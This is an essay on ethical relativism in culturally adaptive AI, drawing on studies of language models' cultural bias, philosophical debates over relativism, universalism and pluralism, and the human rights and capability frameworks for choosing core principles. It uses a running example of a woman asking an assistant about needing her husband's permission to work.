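# Ethical relativism in culturally adaptive AI: when adapting to local norms compromises core principles

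## What culturally adaptive AI is and what relativism means

Culturally adaptive AI is AI whose answers vary with the language, country or community of its users, whether by design or as a side effect of training. Most such systems are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. People ask them about careers, marriages and family quarrels as well as facts. Moral rules on these matters differ from place to place, so a system that adapts to each place can approve in one country what it would condemn in another. Philosophers discuss the ideas behind this worry as moral or ethical relativism, a term that covers several claims that people often confuse.

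Suppose a married woman in Iran asks an assistant whether she needs her husband's permission to work. Article 1117 of the civil code lets a husband prevent his wife from taking work "incompatible with the family interests or the dignity of himself or his wife", as quoted by Impact Iran, a coalition of human-rights groups. The article does not require her to get his permission for every job. The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2024* (2024) cites the same article as its reason for recording that an Iranian woman cannot get a job in the same way as a man.

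Now suppose a woman in Gabon asks the same thing. The World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2022* (2022) reports that Gabon amended its family code in 2021, changing a provision that had given husbands a legal say in the matter. (That edition still counted 18 economies where a husband could legally stop his wife from working.) Her husband and in-laws may still expect her to ask, since such expectations can outlast the law that once backed them. If enough families share the expectation, it is a local norm, meaning a rule of conduct that people in a place widely follow or enforce, whether or not everyone there endorses it.

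The assistant could endorse the rule, telling the woman in Iran that she should ask her husband because he heads the family and his agreement keeps the peace at home. Or it could lecture her that no woman needs a man's permission, that the rule is backward, and that she should refuse to live under it. She might agree with all of that and still not know that Article 1117 supports her husband. The assistant could instead explain the rule without endorsing it, including what the article allows him to block and what it doesn't. It might add that Human Rights Watch (2017), which interviewed 44 women and men about Iran's job market, called the civil code a major source of legal discrimination against working women. The assistant could give the same kinds of reply in Gabon, but Gabon has amended its law, so endorsing the rule there would mean siding with custom against the law.

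Some readers will find a reply that only explains the law evasive. A woman who asks whether she "needs" permission may also want to know what is right, and such a reply would leave that part of her question unanswered. How much more the assistant should say depends on its core principles, the ones its developer wants it to keep regardless of local norms. The equal standing of women is a common candidate for such a principle.

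### How a model comes to adapt

The simplest way a model adapts to a culture is through the language of the question. A model builds its reply from patterns in the text it learned from, and what people write about marriage in Persian differs from what they write in English. The same question can therefore get different advice in the two languages, even if nobody designed the model to do that.

A user or developer can also name a country, and the wording of that cue matters. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a large cross-national survey of beliefs and values, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used four versions of the prompt. The first contained only a translated question, say in Arabic. The second added that the user was from Egypt.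 The third told the model to answer as though it were a person from Egypt, and the fourth asked how a person from Egypt would answer. Instructing a model to answer as, or for, a person from a given country or culture is called cultural prompting.

Naming a country usually moved the answers more than changing the language did, though not always closer to what people in that country had told the survey. The team scored the distance between a model's answers and the survey's on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 started at about 0.34. Asking it to predict a local person's answer cut the distance by 0.07, roughly a fifth, while changing only the language increased it very slightly. Changing only the language didn't help Claude or Qwen either. By contrast, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists an older result in which models of the GPT-3.5 generation came closer to a culture when researchers prompted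 them in its dominant language. The two studies used different models and tests, so the safest reading is that language is an unreliable cue.

A prompt can describe a culture as well as name it, often in a few words. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) turns scores from cross-cultural psychology into such descriptions. China's includes "highly hierarchical, moderately collective", and Germany's includes "moderately equal, highly individualistic". These descriptions don't account for people who differ from the national pattern, such as a Chinese user who disagrees with her parents.

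Further training can also adapt a model, and its effects persist even when the prompt contains no instruction. In fine-tuning, developers continue training a model on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as local writing, survey answers or sample conversations. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes targeted fine-tuning as a remedy for models that fit some countries badly. Developers also ask people to compare replies, then train the model towards the ones they prefer. If most of these raters come from one part of the world, their assumptions about what makes a good answer shape the model, so recruiting raters elsewhere is another way to adapt it.

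A company can combine these methods in a country version, an AI product adjusted for one country's language, law or values. The company might put a fine-tuned model behind a local-language interface, add standing instructions about national law, and block some subjects. The user sees a single assistant and may be unable to tell whether an answer reflects the law, her neighbours' opinions or a decision by the company.

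### Why developers and users want adaptation

Much adaptation raises no moral question. An answer about inheritance or driving age has to be right for where the user lives, and a polite letter in Japanese needs forms of respect that English lacks. Beyond such cases, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) report in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* that researchers commonly aim to make systems mirror a user group's beliefs, values and norms, so that the systems are easier to use and misunderstandings are rarer. Orlowski and colleagues also regard fairness as a reason to adapt. An assistant that understands families in only one culture serves its users unequally.

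The same paper sharply criticizes how the work is done. It argues that developers treat culture as a collection of facts about a nationality, so that knowing where Singapore's Merlion statue stands counts as the same sort of achievement as knowing that Singaporeans value punctuality. The paper borrows the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink, which are identical eyelid movements, though only the wink means anything. Orlowski and colleagues argue that whether a reply fits a culture depends on what a particular user meant in a particular exchange, and that no score for the model as a whole can determine this.

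The assistant can infer from the woman's Iranian nationality which civil code applies to her, but it can infer much less about whether she accepts Article 1117, resents it, or wants help persuading her husband.

### The Western default

Another reason for wanting adaptation is that a model favours some cultures' values even without any cultural instruction. Researchers have reported for several years that models lean towards the values of societies they call WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.

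In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests they ran in 2021 on the original GPT-3, which had little of the safety training added to later models. More than 93% of its training text was in English. They asked it to summarise documents that expressed strong values, and the summaries changed those values. GPT-3 summarised Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique as dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes. The values in United Nations and UNESCO documents changed less, perhaps because negotiators from many countries had already agreed the wording. These were exploratory readings of selected texts, and the model no longer exists.

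A 2024 study by Tao and colleagues used surveys to place five GPT models on a map of the world's values and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports that cultural prompting brought the later GPT versions closer to the local population for 71–81% of countries but did not remove the Western starting point.

The most careful check so far is Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which repeated the exercise with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. One axis of its map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which give more weight to tolerance, trust and having a say. The models answered ten survey questions on matters such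 as the importance of God, respect for authority and whether abortion is justifiable, and the researchers compared the results with those of 88 countries. Ten models gave enough answers to be placed on the map, and all ten, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half.

Half the map is a large area, though, and the models varied widely on the other axis. Their positions were also unstable. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries lie from each other. In 49 of 117 cases, a model's answers varied more across repeated runs and rewordings than answers varied between models. The lean itself has held up in replication, but claims that a model is "closest to Sweden" deserve little trust. Most of the twelve models were small or older, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the main exception.

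Survey questions also differ from the way people normally use an assistant. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used personal dilemmas instead. In one, which is close to the question about permission, a newly married woman writes that her husband, backed by both families, expects her to give up her career. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice that strongly affirmed autonomy, in effect telling users that their careers mattered. Stating a country made the replies more family-minded. Writing in the local language as well made Claude's advice more family-minded and Gemini's less so, each by about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

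Jeripity Venkata also reports how far the advice departed from local opinion, but those figures are weak evidence because each dilemma is matched to a single survey item and other language models did the scoring. Attitudes to divorce, for example, stand in for attitudes to arranged marriage. All three models tended to advise caution when users wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, which complicates the idea that they are uniformly individualist. That caution may come more from the tone of workplace manuals than from any nation's values.

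### Three relativisms, universalism and pluralism

A developer who sees this evidence may conclude that the assistant should respect other cultures more, which can mean very different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026) separates claims about what people believe, what makes moral judgements true, and how to treat those who disagree.

Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter more than whatever they agree on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* retells an illustration from Herodotus. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, as a people called the Callatiae did, and they answered that nothing would. The Callatiae were just as horrified at the thought of burning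 theirs, as the Greeks did. Anthropologists and philosophers dispute whether such stories reveal different values or one value, honouring the dead, expressed through different beliefs.

Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a society or moral framework. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" can be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and there is no society-independent fact about whether polygamy is wrong.

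Normative relativism is the view that people ought not to judge or interfere with the practices of those whose morality differs from their own. A foreign charity acts on normative relativism if it dislikes Article 1117 but refuses on principle to criticise it, because Iranians have their own morality.

Universalism is the view that some moral principles hold for everyone, whatever their culture. A universalist about slavery says it was wrong even in societies where nearly every free person thought it natural. Universalism allows some moral rules to vary between cultures, and it does not specify which principles are universal.

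Ethical pluralism holds that several ways of life and orderings of values can be sound, but not all of them. A pluralist might say that a family that expects the eldest child to stay near her ageing parents and a family that urges her to take a job abroad are both living well, but that a family that sells her is not. Johnson and colleagues distinguish pluralism from monism, which recognises a single moral truth, and from relativism, which they describe as denying that shared standards are possible. These positions can overlap. The philosopher David Wong calls his own position "pluralistic relativism", and a pluralist can also be a universalist about a short list of principles.

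Accepting one kind of relativism does not commit a person to the others, though people often assume it does. An anthropologist who documents profound disagreement over whether wives should work, concludes that one side is mistaken, and campaigns against its laws is only a descriptive relativist. Someone else may think that moral truth always depends on a society's framework, yet find that these frameworks mostly agree. He is a metaethical relativist who rejects the descriptive claim. He need not be tolerant either, because his own framework may require him to oppose laws like Article 1117 in other societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers deny that relativism implies tolerance. A third person may believe that one moral truth binds everybody, that societies largely agree about it, and that it includes a duty not to criticize or interfere with other peoples'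 customs. She accepts normative relativism without the other two.

Anthropologists also use "cultural relativism" for the method of understanding a practice in its own setting before judging it, or without judging it at all. An assistant that explains Article 1117 accurately is following something like that method, and its developer could hold any of the views above.

### Two ways to fail

A culturally adaptive assistant can go wrong by imposing one culture's values on everyone else. The American Anthropological Association raised this concern in 1947, when it sent the United Nations a statement criticising what some saw as a Western attempt to impose its own values in the name of universal rights, though many of its own members disagreed with the statement. A company can do this unintentionally, because a model trained mostly on English text and rated mostly by Westerners may present their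 assumptions as common sense. The lecture to the woman in Iran is an obvious example, and advice that assumes she would leave a disapproving family is a subtler one.

Culturally adaptive AI can also go wrong by endorsing whatever view is locally dominant. Critics have long warned that relativism makes slavery just in a slave society and sexist practices right in a sexist culture, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the charge. Most relativists reject this inference. An assistant can make the error without holding any philosophical position, because it has learned to agree with whatever views a user's stated nationality seems to suggest.

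Efforts to correct the first fault can produce the second. The usual test of cultural fit gives a model a higher score the closer its answers are to a country's survey answers, and the survey includes questions about gender roles. A model with a perfect score would answer those questions with each population's own prevailing view of women. Wedgwood and colleagues use such a score but decline to say that a high one is always good.

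## Whether respecting cultures commits one to relativism

A developer who trains an assistant to match each country's survey answers can defend the choice as a matter of respect. Written out in full, the defence is a slide from an observation about societies to an instruction for the system:

1. Societies disagree about morality.
2. So no morality is true for all of them.
3. So no one may judge another society.
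4. So a system built elsewhere should follow the local norm.

Line 1 is descriptive relativism, line 2 is the negative half of metaethical relativism, line 3 is normative relativism, and line 4 is a policy. Each line after the first needs a further reason to follow from the one above it, so a person can respect other cultures and accept any one of these lines without accepting the next. Relativists have tried to supply some of these reasons. Their best arguments give real support to line 2 but very little to line 4.

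### How deeply societies disagree

Everyone agrees that moral customs vary, but the anthropologist Ruth Benedict drew an unusually bold conclusion from this. In *Patterns of Culture*, as quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wrote that the three societies she had studied were pursuing different ends by different means. She added that nobody could judge one society's ends in terms of another's because they were "incommensurable", meaning they have no common measure. Even so, hardly anyone claims that societies share no values, since a society indifferent to its children would die out.

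The philosopher David Wong makes the more measured claim that there are two broad approaches to morality, one centred on family and community and the other on individual rights and freedom. The newly married woman in Jeripity Venkata's career dilemma has to choose between them.

Critics answer that relativists exaggerate how much cultures disagree about morality. In a chapter called "The Challenge of Cultural Relativism", the philosopher James Rachels imagined a society whose members won't eat cows because they believe that the souls of the dead live in them. His readers also think it wrong to eat dead relatives, so the two societies share a value but disagree about whether a cow can house a relative's soul. The psychologist Karl Duncker made a similar point about Inuit who killed an aged parent to spare the parent suffering. He argued that when everyone involved understands the killing as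 mercy, it is a different act from the one other societies condemn as murder.

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether a disagreement would persist if both sides agreed on all the relevant facts. Some of the support for a rule like Article 1117 would disappear. If a man backs it because he thinks children suffer when their mothers work, evidence could change his mind. Studies of children would not sway someone who believes that a husband simply has authority over his wife, because that belief is not a factual claim.

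Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, objects to how researchers gather the evidence. Before reporting that a culture believes wives should obey, a researcher has to decide whose opinions count as the culture's, and will tend to pass over members who disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the older picture of cultures to a Mondrian painting, with separate blocks of colour, and the critics' picture to an animated Jackson Pollock.

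Donald Davidson argued that wholesale moral disagreement is impossible. If a translator renders a foreign word as "tree" and then finds that most of the speakers' beliefs about "trees" are false, she should suspect that she has mistranslated the word. Davidson thought the same applied to words like "good". The argument is weaker if moral words work more like "amusing", since people can differ greatly in what amuses them.

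Other critics point to positive agreement among cultures. Versions of the Golden Rule appear in the *Analects* of Confucius and in some Buddhist texts, and the theologian Hans Küng held that the major religions share a global ethic that includes the moral equality of men and women. Küng's claim needs as much scrutiny as Benedict's, because communities that say men and women have equal worth have often given husbands authority over their wives.

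Relativists can accept much of this. Dissent within a society is further evidence of moral disagreement, and Wong needs only the modest thesis that societies rank shared values differently, so a weaker version of line 1 still stands. But if moral disagreement exists within countries as well as between them, a user's nationality is weaker evidence of her moral views than line 4 assumes.

### From disagreement to the denial of universal truth

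Even if the disagreement were as deep as Benedict thought, line 2 wouldn't follow. Rachels pointed out that some societies have believed the earth is flat, and nobody concludes from this that it has no definite shape. Philosophers generally accept that disagreement alone doesn't prove line 2.

Careful relativists therefore add the premise that reason cannot settle many of the most basic moral disagreements. Two people may know the same facts, make no error of logic, and still differ because they started from different moral frameworks. Universalists reply that somebody has usually made a mistake, perhaps out of prejudice or self-interest. A husband who benefits from his wife's unpaid work at home has an obvious motive for thinking that she belongs there. But it is harder to show that the motive produced the belief. Universalists also disagree with each other about which moral theory, such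 as Kant's or Aristotle's, would settle such disputes.

Relativists take that failure to agree as further evidence for relativism, but philosophers disagree just as stubbornly about relativism itself. By the relativists' reasoning, there would then be no objective truth about whether relativism is correct. Relativists have to accept that result or show that disputes about the nature of morality are easier to resolve than disputes about marriage.

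Even if reason can't settle moral disputes, relativism doesn't follow. A sceptic would conclude that nobody knows what is right, and others would conclude that moral judgements are neither true nor false. A relativist makes the stronger claim that a society's code is true or justified for its members, and she needs an argument for it.

Gilbert Harman based his relativism on the word "ought". In his sense of the word, telling someone that he ought to do something implies that he has reasons that could motivate him to do it. These reasons depend on what a person wants and intends, so being rational doesn't supply them. People come to share them by agreeing, mostly tacitly, on how to behave. An "ought" of this kind therefore holds only among the parties to an agreement, and an act can be right under one agreement and wrong under another.

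Many philosophers reject Harman's starting point. They think a moral judgement can apply to a person whether or not he has any motive to follow it, so a husband who cares nothing for his wife's wishes may still be wronging her. Some relativists, including Wong, also criticise the link Harman drew between moral judgements and motives.

J. David Velleman defends relativism without appealing to disagreement. Drawing on ethnography and history, he argues that communities construct their own kinds of action. He holds that people's reasons for acting arise from the need to make sense of one another in order to live together, so no reason exists apart from some community's perspective and a morality is valid only locally. For example, a wife who asks her husband about a job may, in one family, be consulting him as any couple would before a big decision, while in another she may be submitting to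 his rule. An outsider who hears only the words could misjudge either case. However, Velleman's view makes it hard to explain how people sometimes learn from foreign moralities and come to think them better than their own.

Wong bases his case on an experience he calls moral ambivalence, in which a person disagrees with someone else's moral judgement, sees that the other is being reasonable, and becomes less sure that her own view is the only right one. Someone who left home for a career may feel this about a sister who stayed to look after their parents. Wong thinks the best explanation is that more than one morality is true. How often people have this experience is an empirical question, and experiments suggest that many people treat some moral questions as having a single right answer and others as not. A universalist can also explain the example of the sisters by saying that both choices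 are permissible.

### What a relativist can still reject

Wong's "pluralistic relativism" holds that there can be more than one true morality, but it gives equal weight to the limits on what can count as one. He derives these limits from what morality is for. People are partly self-interested and have to cooperate, so a morality must promote cooperation. It must also promote individual flourishing and let people act effectively and form a stable identity. People learn to do this in families and other close relationships, so impersonal duties must leave room for personal ties. Any adequate morality will also include reciprocity, the return of good for good in some proportion. A code that doesn't meet these requirements isn't true for anyone, however many people accept it.

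A custom by which husband and wife consult each other about work easily satisfies these constraints. A custom by which a husband can forbid his wife to take any job and owes her nothing in return seems to lack reciprocity, and it leaves her few ways to act effectively. But the constraints are broad enough that a defender of the custom could answer that the husband owes her support in return for his authority. Wong's constraints rule out crude subordination more clearly than they establish women's equal standing.

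David Copp reaches a similar result. In his theory, an act is wrong only in relation to a justified moral code, and a code is justified for a society only if that society would be rationally required to choose it. That depends partly on the society's values, which vary, but more on its basic needs, such as maintaining its population and its system of cooperation from one generation to the next. Copp thinks these needs are the same everywhere, so all justified codes will be much alike. Each will require people to promote one another's basic needs, which for Copp include physical survival, self-respect and friendship.

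The argument depends on those needs outweighing a society's other values, and a critic can doubt that they always do. Societies that confined wives to the home reproduced themselves for centuries, so the case against a husband's veto would have to rest on the woman's need for self-respect. Defenders of the veto will deny that it harms her self-respect.

Neither philosopher, then, can give a developer a complete list of core principles. They do show that a person can accept line 2 and still think some local norms are mistaken, even ones that nearly everyone in a place endorses.

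### The reformer and her society

Rachels also raised the problem of moral reformers. If an act is right whenever a society's code allows it, anyone who campaigns against the code is wrong by definition until the campaign succeeds. An assistant that reasoned this way would have to tell an Iranian woman campaigning against Article 1117 that she had misunderstood morality.

Relativists can reply that right and wrong depend on what a code's most basic standards actually imply, and that a whole society can be mistaken about this. Opponents of slavery in the United States before the Civil War argued partly from values that their fellow citizens already professed. A campaigner against a husband's veto could be right in the same way if her society already believes in fairness between spouses. This reply allows many reformers to be right, but perhaps not one who rejects the basic standards themselves.

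The relativist must also explain why a society's standards bind its members at all. One suggestion is that they bind because the society's reasonable and well-informed members would accept them. But then it is unclear why the agreement of reasonable people elsewhere shouldn't count too. Another, in the spirit of Harman, is that the standards come from a bargain. But real bargains reflect unequal power, and a rule gains little moral authority from wives who accepted it because they couldn't safely refuse.

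People also belong to several groups at once. The woman in Gabon lives under both her country's amended law and her family's older custom. The two codes conflict, and metaethical relativism gives no way to decide which one makes a moral judgement true for her. Some relativists might avoid the problem by making moral truth relative to each individual, but they would then give up a main attraction of the theory, its view of morality as something people share.

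Wong and Copp can answer Rachels more easily than a simple relativist can. On their accounts, a reformer may appeal to the constraints that any morality must meet, and her neighbours' opinion does not decide whether she is right.

### Why relativism does not require tolerance

Bernard Williams argued in *Morality* (1972) that relativists contradict themselves when they conclude that it is wrong to condemn or interfere with other societies. They start from the premise that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", but they mean the conclusion to hold for everybody, so it uses a non-relative sense of "wrong" that the premise rules out.

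Claiming that tolerance is itself a relative truth doesn't help much. If moral truth varies with a society's code, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in one society and false in another. A society whose code requires it to convert its neighbours by force would be acting rightly by its own standards in doing so, and under relativism its neighbours would have no universal principle on which to object.

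Line 3 also depends on whose standards a judgement should use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the more common kind of metaethical relativism the relevant standards are those of the person judging. A Canadian relativist of this kind can call Article 1117 unjust by Canadian standards or by her own community's, as long as she doesn't claim that her verdict is true for everyone. On the rarer view, she can still judge other people, but only by their own standards.

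Wong tried to rebuild the link between relativism and tolerance by adding an ethical principle. Roughly, people should not interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them if those others were rational and well informed. Suppose one society's true morality includes a right to freedom of the press, and another's restricts the press for the good of the community. The first society may have no argument that would give the second a reason to accept interference, so under the principle it should not interfere. Relativism supports tolerance here by widening the range of cases in which no justification is available, but the argument also depends on the principle, which Wong took from Kant, who was not a relativist.

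In later work, Wong argues that any adequate morality will include accommodation, a commitment to live peacefully with people one disagrees with, to learn from them and to compromise. Accommodation is an attractive basis for an assistant's manners, but Wong's argument for it starts from the universal part of his theory, the claim that every morality must serve cooperation.

In some studies, people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant. Jesse Prinz, another relativist, counts such an effect in the theory's favour even if the theory doesn't justify tolerance. The findings are mostly correlations, and they concern how people behave, so they don't settle how people ought to behave.

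Williams himself accepted a limited form of relativism, which he called the "relativism of distance". He distinguished outlooks that are real options for us from those that we only know about. Nobody today could adopt the outlook of a medieval samurai, so he thought it pointless to call that outlook just or unjust. Critics ask why being unable to adopt an outlook should stop anyone from judging it. Even if Williams was right, his exception is of little use to an AI developer. People in Tehran and Toronto read one another's books and sometimes move to each other's cities, so their ways of life are real options for each other. Williams thought moral appraisal was appropriate in such cases.

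Universalists can be as tolerant as anyone. Judging that a society is wrong about something doesn't commit a person to interfering with it, and liberals such as Locke and Mill argued for toleration without relying on relativism.

### The anthropologists' change of position

Anthropologists had to deal with line 3 in practice. In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO asked thinkers around the world for their views. Melville Herskovits, who like Benedict had studied under the anthropologist Franz Boas, replied with a text that the American Anthropological Association published as its own statement without a vote of its members. The Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* describes him as writing in a personal capacity. In *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale reports finding a letter that complicates this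 account. In it, Herskovits told the Association's president that he had revised the draft so that the Association could send it to the United Nations.

In the 1947 "Statement on Human Rights", Herskovits argued that individuals develop their personalities through their culture, and concluded that respect for individuals entails respect for cultural differences. This does not always follow, because a woman formed by a culture may reject part of it, and respecting her may then mean siding with her against a local norm. The statement also holds that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom", which gives a dissident little basis for claiming that her society's norms make her unfree.

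Herskovits's political case was stronger. *Human rights* (Englund, 2016) defends the statement against the charge of relativism and stresses its account of colonial history. Herskovits observed that talk of freedom did little to convince peoples who couldn't govern themselves, and that slave owners had written some of the Declaration's most admired forerunners. He also complained that people overlooked the similarities between cultures, and that colonial rulers had used cultural difference as a means of control. These are objections to hypocrisy and domination, and a universalist can accept all of them. The South African-born anthropologist Max Gluckman later warned against stressing difference because, under segregation, the government treated people as different in order to treat them as inferior.

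The statement appeared two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, and critics asked how it could be consistent with condemning the Nazis if each society defines freedom for itself. Herskovits had included a qualification, suggesting that where a state oppressed people, its "underlying cultural values" could bring them to see what their government was doing. The anthropologist Julian Steward objected in 1948 that the clause looked like a loophole for excluding Germany from the tolerance the statement asked for, and that it undermined the whole position.

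Philosophers still argue over the general form of this objection. A relativist can reply that anyone who cites the Holocaust as an objective wrong has assumed what the argument was meant to prove. Critics answer that they are more certain the Holocaust was wrong than they could be of any premise in favour of relativism. Harman partly avoided the objection by limiting his theory to judgements about what a person ought to have done, so that someone who was not party to Hitler's agreements could still call him evil. Philippa Foot held that the attempt to exterminate the Jews was objectively wrong, but that some other moral questions have only relative answers.

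According to Wilson (2014), in *Human Rights*, events in Guatemala did more than philosophy to change the anthropologists' minds. During a 36-year war, the army razed 440 villages and killed up to 200,000 people, most of them indigenous civilians. Many American anthropologists who had worked in Guatemala denounced the killing and stopped believing that underlying cultural values would restrain the state, since racism towards the Maya seemed to be one of those values.

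In 1999, members of the American Anthropological Association voted to adopt a new text, the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. It takes the Universal Declaration as its baseline and builds on later treaties, including the convention on discrimination against women. It affirms that people and groups have a right to realise their capacity for culture "so long as such activities do not diminish the same capacities of others". The Association accepts a duty to protest when a society denies that capacity to some of its own members. The declaration also keeps part of Herskovits's complaint, by preferring respect for actual human differences to what it calls the abstract legal uniformity of Western tradition. The 2020 statement reaffirms this position and adds that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of human rights on another.

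The anthropologists found that they could keep studying each culture in its own terms while condemning some of what they saw. Their change of mind doesn't prove that universalism is true. Goodale, who has studied UNESCO's survey in detail, thinks it implausible that the replies showed that human rights are universal.

### From not judging to following the norm

Even if line 3 is true, it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to accept line 4. A person who declines to judge a custom hasn't agreed to promote it. An anthropologist can refuse to criticise a husband's veto without advising wives to obey it. Likewise, an assistant whose developer believes that outsiders shouldn't judge can explain what Article 1117 allows and let users judge it for themselves.

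Following the norm may even break the rule against judging. If people in a place disagree about whether wives need permission, an assistant that endorses the majority's view judges against the minority, which may include the woman asking.

To reach line 4, a developer needs a positive reason to defer, such as that people know their own circumstances better than a foreign company does. That is often a good reason to listen to a user, but it is no reason to weigh her husband's opinion above hers.

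### Policies open to an undecided developer

A developer can choose among policies without settling the metaethical question. Relativists and universalists can both have an assistant explain a norm without endorsing it and vary its advice where several answers are sound. A universalist who is also a pluralist has no objection to an assistant giving ageing parents' wishes more weight when a user shows that she gives them more weight herself.

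Universalists and relativists can also both keep core principles everywhere, though they would justify it differently. A universalist can hold that women's equal standing is a truth for everyone. A relativist who judges by her own community's standards can treat it as one of those standards and build her products accordingly. Followers of Wong or Copp can argue that some norms fail tests that every morality must meet. These differences affect what the assistant can honestly tell the woman in Iran. The universalist's assistant could say that a rule wrongs her, whatever her society thinks. The relativist's assistant could say that the rule conflicts with the assistant's principles or with values her society professes.

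A policy of endorsing whatever norm prevails has far less support. Universalists must reject it when the norm violates a universal principle, and Wong and Copp must reject it when the norm does not meet their constraints. The policy suits only a relativist who thinks the prevailing code determines what is right for everyone living under it. She must also be able to say which of a user's several communities supplies the code, and she would still need a reason to base advice on that code instead of just describing it.

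In principle, either camp could support lecturing the woman in Iran, but neither has to. Universalists who are sure that Article 1117 is unjust may still think that a foreign company's software should not comment on the law unless asked, because they could be wrong about the woman's situation or because the company already has too much influence over what people hear. If the woman asks what the assistant thinks of the law, these universalists would want it to answer plainly.

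## Choosing the principles that do not change

A developer who decides to keep core principles everywhere still has to choose them. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) criticizes AI researchers for often assuming a consensus on the values they build into models, although people around the world disagree about values. The paper proposes universal human rights as an explicit set of values. Philosophers have suggested other starting points, including Martha Nussbaum's list of capabilities, Michael Walzer's "thin" morality, and agreements in which people accept the same rules for different reasons.

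These proposals are easier to compare using a single case. A father asks an assistant whether his 13-year-old daughter should leave school. She has finished primary school. Her brother will go on to secondary school, but most families in their district keep girls at home from about her age.

### Human rights

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* in 1948 as a shared standard for every country to work towards. Its thirty articles set out rights ranging from freedom from torture to rest and leisure, which everyone holds regardless of sex, religion or national origin. The drafters gave little argument for these rights. They appealed to the equal dignity of all human beings and left out mention of God or nature because they couldn't agree on where dignity comes from. Supporters therefore rely heavily on governments' continued consent to these rights.

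Article 26 requires elementary education to be free and compulsory, and higher education to be open to all on merit. The daughter has finished elementary school, so the compulsory part no longer covers her, though a government that closed its secondary schools to girls would be discriminating by sex. The father might point out that Article 26 also gives parents a prior right to choose the kind of education their children receive. The drafters added this right with Nazi control of schools in mind. The right would support him in choosing a religious school or a girls' school, but it is a poor basis for keeping her out of school.

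Later texts are clearer about a 13-year-old girl. The Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to make secondary education accessible to every child. According to Scoop's *30 Articles of the UDHR*, every country except the United States has ratified it. In the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), governments reaffirmed equal access to education at all levels and urged states to remove customs that discriminate against and harm girls. This applies directly to what families in the district do.

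UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021, applies these ideas to AI. It asks governments to ensure that AI narrows the gap between girls' and boys' education and does not reproduce gender stereotypes. It says developers should take local customs and religious traditions fully into account, "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights". It also leaves individuals and groups free to define a good quality of life for themselves, as long as their definition doesn't violate anyone's rights or dignity. States apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and the United States, where many of the largest AI developers are based, was not a UNESCO member at the time of its adoption.

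Most of these texts are addressed to governments. Chatham House (2023), a London policy institute, stresses that companies also have responsibilities under human rights law, but a developer still has to work out what a right to education means for a reply to a father. That right plainly rules out telling him that girls there don't need more schooling, though it gives little guidance on how hard to argue with him, or on what to suggest if the nearest secondary school is two hours' walk away.

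### Capabilities

Nussbaum asks what people are actually able to do and be. In many places a girl has a legal right to secondary education but no safe road to the school and too much housework to attend. Nussbaum would say she lacks the capability to get an education. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment, and argues that governments should bring every citizen above a threshold in each. Education falls under "senses, imagination, and thought", and it has to go beyond literacy and basic mathematics. Nussbaum usually wants people to be free not to use a capability, so someone with plenty of food may choose to fast. She makes an exception for children and supports compulsory schooling, because a girl who leaves early loses options she would need as an adult.

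To justify the list across cultures, Nussbaum starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and tests it against people's considered judgements. Her discussions with women in India led her to put more weight on bodily integrity and on control over one's environment, which includes owning property. She keeps each entry general so that countries can implement it in their own ways, for example by teaching girls separately.

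Critics ask why an American philosopher should write the list, and whether she would have changed it if the women she met had told her that obedience mattered more. She answers in part that some of the preferences people express are adaptive, meaning that they formed them by adjusting to restricted options. A girl who has never met an educated woman, for example, may say that school isn't for her. But a theorist who discounts disagreement this way needs independent evidence that a preference is adaptive. Otherwise, nobody could show that her list was wrong. Amartya Sen, who founded the capability approach, declined to endorse a fixed list and preferred to leave the choice to public discussion.

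Nussbaum also argues that more of one capability can't make up for too little of another. If a poor family can't eat without a daughter's work, either sending her to school or keeping her at home wrongs someone, so Nussbaum asks how a government could spare the family the choice. She cites Kerala, in southern India, where schools offered flexible hours and a midday meal. This example doesn't settle what the family should do in the meantime, but it suggests that an assistant should ask a father what keeps his daughter out of school before arguing with him about whether girls should be educated.

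### Thin morality

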